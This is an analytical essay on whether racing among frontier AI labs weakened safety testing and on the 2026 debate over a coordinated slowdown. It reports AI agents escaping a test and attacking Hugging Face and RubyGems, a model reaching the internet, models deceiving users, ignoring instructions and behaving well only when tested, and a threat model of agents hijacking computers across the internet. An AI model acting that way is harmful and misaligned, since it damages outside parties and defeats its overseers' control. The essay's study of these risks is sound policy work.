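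But each decision also had a commercial reason. A company whose models have just hacked other businesses faces lawsuits and angry regulators. A model that deceives its users and ignores their instructions would probably lose customers. The pauses were also short, and none of them shows how long OpenAI would have waited without a close rival.

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. It's unclear how much OpenAI knew at the time, but better monitoring might have led it to pause earlier than it did in August.

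### Signs of haste

The evidence that companies have rushed is mostly older. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The best known report came from the Financial Times in April 2025. People familiar with the work said that pressure to release quickly had led OpenAI to give staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, compared with months in the past.

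Shorter tests aren't always worse, because a computer can run thousands of known tests overnight. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) notes that OpenAI was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though it had not abandoned human testing. Automation helps less with some dangers, which a skilled person can find only by spending weeks trying to misuse a model.

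Three safety reports from the spring and summer of 2025 were late or missing:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

When a report is late, customers and outside researchers have to trust the company in the first weeks after the model's release. The company may have run all the tests and been slow to write them up. All three cases happened while the lead was changing hands every few weeks, which is consistent with a race but doesn't show that rivals were the reason.

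Staff have given more direct testimony. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao of Meta added a comment in support.

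The signatories know what happens inside the companies, and several help make the decisions. But they were asking for government help, so they had a reason to stress outside pressure. The statement also gives no example of a safety measure that a company dropped because of a rival.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was blunter. When he left the industry in September, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction at more than 10%. That is his estimate of the overall danger, and he might give the same one if Anthropic had no competitors.

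Competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

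The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But the only evidence is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

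### How Meta and xAI compare with the leaders

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on their policies, test results and management. These are the overall grades from the December 2025 edition:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |

The two late entrants did worst on the index. But no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems far more capable than people, so the leaders are ahead mainly on the easier parts of the problem. The index also depends heavily on what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little would get a poor grade. The grades are a year old and predate all of Meta's Muse models.

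xAI's record fits its grade. In July 2025, the day before it launched Grok 4, it was dealing with a scandal in which an earlier Grok had praised Hitler on X. It had promised a final version of its safety policy by May of that year and published it in August. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after Grok made sexualized images of real people without their consent. These were failures to stop fairly obvious misuse, so they say more about xAI's ordinary care than about exotic risks.

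Meta's record is more mixed. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Yet Meta says it later held Muse back for months.

Entering the race late does not necessarily make a company careless. Anthropic entered six years after OpenAI and got the same grade. Founders' priorities also differed: former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic largely because they were concerned about safety, while xAI took shape around Musk's preference for speed. Anthropic and xAI would probably have behaved differently even if they had entered at the same time.

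Figures on safety investment would be more useful than grades, but the companies publish almost none. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised that over four years it would give 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything like that amount. OpenAI had just disbanded the team, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

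Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because its computing capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the capacity it had secured when it made the promise was roughly what it had at the end of 2023, 20% of that would be only about 2% of the total by the end of 2025.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes more vaguely that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to safety and related public work, which could mean 5% or 40%. Companies also disagree about what to count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can count the same engineer's work under its safety budget or its product budget. Gan's figure of 5% of compute is an assumption, and nobody has published measurements good enough to check it.

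### The case for slowing down together

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the general direction.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, so capabilities could outrun safety work. The second was the risk from agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident but were more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents might be able to take over much of the internet by hijacking other people's computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

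He also answered an old objection to pauses, which is that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to scheme or carry out attacks. Researchers can now observe these problems in real systems, and he believes that one or two more years of study could greatly reduce the risk. (Musk had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI.)

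His September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek a deal with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. In the meantime the companies had signed only a voluntary agreement at the White House.

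On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said companies should prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for an international agreement that humans must always control AI.

The strongest part of the case is that a common rule removes the penalty for being careful. If Anthropic alone waits 75 days, OpenAI can use those days to pass it, but neither loses its place if both wait. Amodei points out that some such agreements are legally difficult without the government's help, because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

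Slowing down may also do less harm than it seems. At a conference in September, Amodei guessed that businesses were getting only 5% or 10% of the possible value from existing AI. If that's roughly right, customers could keep benefiting from current models for years.

### The case for leaving it to each company

Zuckerberg rejected the idea three days after Amodei's essay. He wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so labs already have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". He cited Muse as a product that a company delayed without asking its rivals to do the same. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) also reports his view that a company with safety concerns can pause by itself.

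This is a good argument about harm to customers, as the example of the English hospitals suggests. Meta has billions of users and a lot to lose if its reputation suffers.

The argument is much weaker when the victim isn't a customer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after breaking out of a test, not while doing a job for a customer. Hugging Face couldn't have prevented the attack by choosing another product. Zuckerberg also assumes that customers can recognize a safe model, which is harder when the model has learned to behave well during tests.

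Liability could fill part of this gap, because a company that harms outsiders may have to compensate them. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the firm's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Courts also act only after the harm, which doesn't help if the harm is permanent. Amodei wants to add regulation without weakening liability, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on this.

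Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies should stop to fix any problem they notice and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He may be right about ordinary bugs, since a company that works faster can also fix them faster. But pacing is meant for problems that a company doesn't yet know how to fix or can't detect.

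David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked in September why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). In its strongest form, this objection is about sincerity. If Amodei believes that Anthropic's next model could be dangerous, he can decide not to train it, and it's suspicious if he will hold off only when his competitors have to stop too.

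Anthropic did slow down alone, though only by six weeks. A person can also sincerely want everyone to stop while thinking that stopping alone would achieve little. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small, specialized models that businesses use. He has a point about costs. If the rules cost a company $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate, but more than a typical startup could afford.

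A law can exempt the startup, though. California's existing law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large training runs. A law with a similar threshold would still cover Meta and xAI, so it would give the leaders little protection from small firms and none from rich ones. The problem with such an exemption is that small models can be dangerous too, as VandeHei and Allen note, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

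Sacks has also attacked the motives behind the alarm, suggesting that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. That suggestion is less convincing because more than a thousand employees had asked for help with pacing in July, well before Coxon left.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics on the left are just as suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. He doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. Wimbish and Dayen call the plan a step toward a cartel and suggest that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason for it.

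The cartel argument is a serious one. Training new models is among these companies' largest costs, and each has to keep paying because its rivals do. If they all agreed to train less often, they could save billions while still selling their current models. OpenAI, which is losing heavily, would welcome the savings. A law with outside enforcement is less open to this abuse than a private agreement, because a regulator could allow companies to coordinate on safety tests but not on prices.

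If people were simply following their companies' interests, one would expect the leaders to want a slowdown and the followers to oppose it.

| Person | Company's position in autumn 2026 | View of a coordinated slowdown | How it might affect the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic: first in revenue, first or level in capability | For | Protects its lead and saves money on training |
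| Sam Altman | OpenAI: close to Anthropic in capability, losing money | For | Saves money on training |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind: third or lower in capability | For | Gives it time to catch up if only the leaders must slow down |
| Elon Musk | xAI: further behind, renting chips to Anthropic | For | Gives it time too, but could reduce demand for its chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta: catching up after its restart | Against | Could stop it from catching up if everyone must slow down |
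| Jensen Huang | Nvidia: sells chips to AI developers | Against | Could reduce demand for its chips |

The pattern fits Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang, but Hassabis and Musk supported the idea even though their companies trail the leaders. Supporters have also had to give up very little so far. Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

Which companies gain depends on the details of the rule. If the leader is 60 days ahead and everyone has to wait 75 days before using a new model to build the next, the leader will still be 60 days ahead. But if the rule applies only above a level of capability that the follower hasn't reached, the follower can close the whole gap while the leader waits. Leaders should therefore prefer a rule that applies to everyone, and followers should prefer one with a high threshold.

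Even a rule that slowed every company could shrink the leader's advantage. If models double in capability every four months, a company with a two-month lead has models 1.4 times as capable as its follower's. If the rule stretches the doubling time to eight months, the same lead makes them only 1.2 times as capable. So the claim that a slowdown would lock in the current ranking is too simple, at least for capability. The ranking by revenue might be more stable, because Anthropic could keep its business customers while its rivals had nothing much better to offer them.

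Followers gain most when they keep going while the leaders slow down. But a leader can pause for about as long as the refusing company is behind before it loses its place, so Meta's refusal limits how long a pause can last more than whether one can happen. Forlini went too far in arguing in October that Meta's new models had ended any hope of pacing because coordination fails if one party refuses to comply. Meta was close behind for a couple of weeks that month, and a pause then could have lost the leaders their place. By mid-November they had pulled away again, which gave them some room to wait.

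Whether pacing is a good idea doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Anthropic might be right about the danger even if it would make money from a slowdown, and Meta might be right that the law would be badly written even if it would lose money.

### Testing whether competition was the cause

Competition isn't the only thing that could have changed what these companies did. The main explanations lead to different expectations.

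| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The same company takes less care when a rival is close and more when it has a clear lead | OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned rivals when they loosened their policies, but both also slowed down during a close race |
| Company culture | Companies facing the same rivals behave differently for years | Anthropic and xAI got very different safety grades |
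| Regulation | Practices change when a law takes effect, mainly for the models it covers | OpenAI wrote a separate framework for models under the EU's AI Act |
| More capable models | Companies act after their models do something dangerous, whoever is ahead | OpenAI stopped training after the Hugging Face attack and again after a model got onto the internet |

Each pause at OpenAI in 2026 followed a specific incident, so the best explanation for that year's pauses is that models had become more capable. Competition best explains the policy changes, because Anthropic gave it as a reason. It may also explain why the pauses were so short, but nobody can check that without knowing how long the companies would have waited if they had not been competing.

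The causes of any change in OpenAI's behavior are particularly hard to separate in August 2026, because three could have been acting at once. The EU's powers to enforce its rules on the largest models began on 2 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI was then trying to catch Anthropic.

A better test would follow one company over time and use events that it didn't plan. A rival's surprise release, for example, suddenly changes the pressure on a company without changing its culture, the laws it must follow or its own models. Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 put OpenAI under such pressure. If OpenAI had recorded before that release how long it planned to test its next model, comparing the plan with the actual testing time would give fairly good evidence of whether the pressure affected testing. One case could still be a coincidence, so researchers would need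 to compare many.

Detecting whether a close rival shortens a company's testing time could take years. Suppose testing time typically varies by about 20 days from one model to the next, and a close rival shortens it by 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 63 releases with a close rival and another 63 without one. Five companies that each released six major models a year would take more than four years to produce that many.

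The effect of regulation is easier to study. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under EU law, while its older Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, which doesn't depend on the law's compute thresholds. Researchers could compare how carefully OpenAI tests models just above a threshold and just below it. Both groups of models would come from the same company and face the same rivals, so a large difference in testing would probably be due to the law.

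All of this requires better records. The most useful would show how many days passed between the end of training and release, how much compute and staff time went into safety tests, and which tests the company shortened or skipped, with the reason it gave at the time. A company is unlikely to publish a list of skipped tests. But Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and METR's staff have already spent weeks there. If other developers did the same, the evaluators could keep the same records at each company and publish the totals without revealing any company's secrets.
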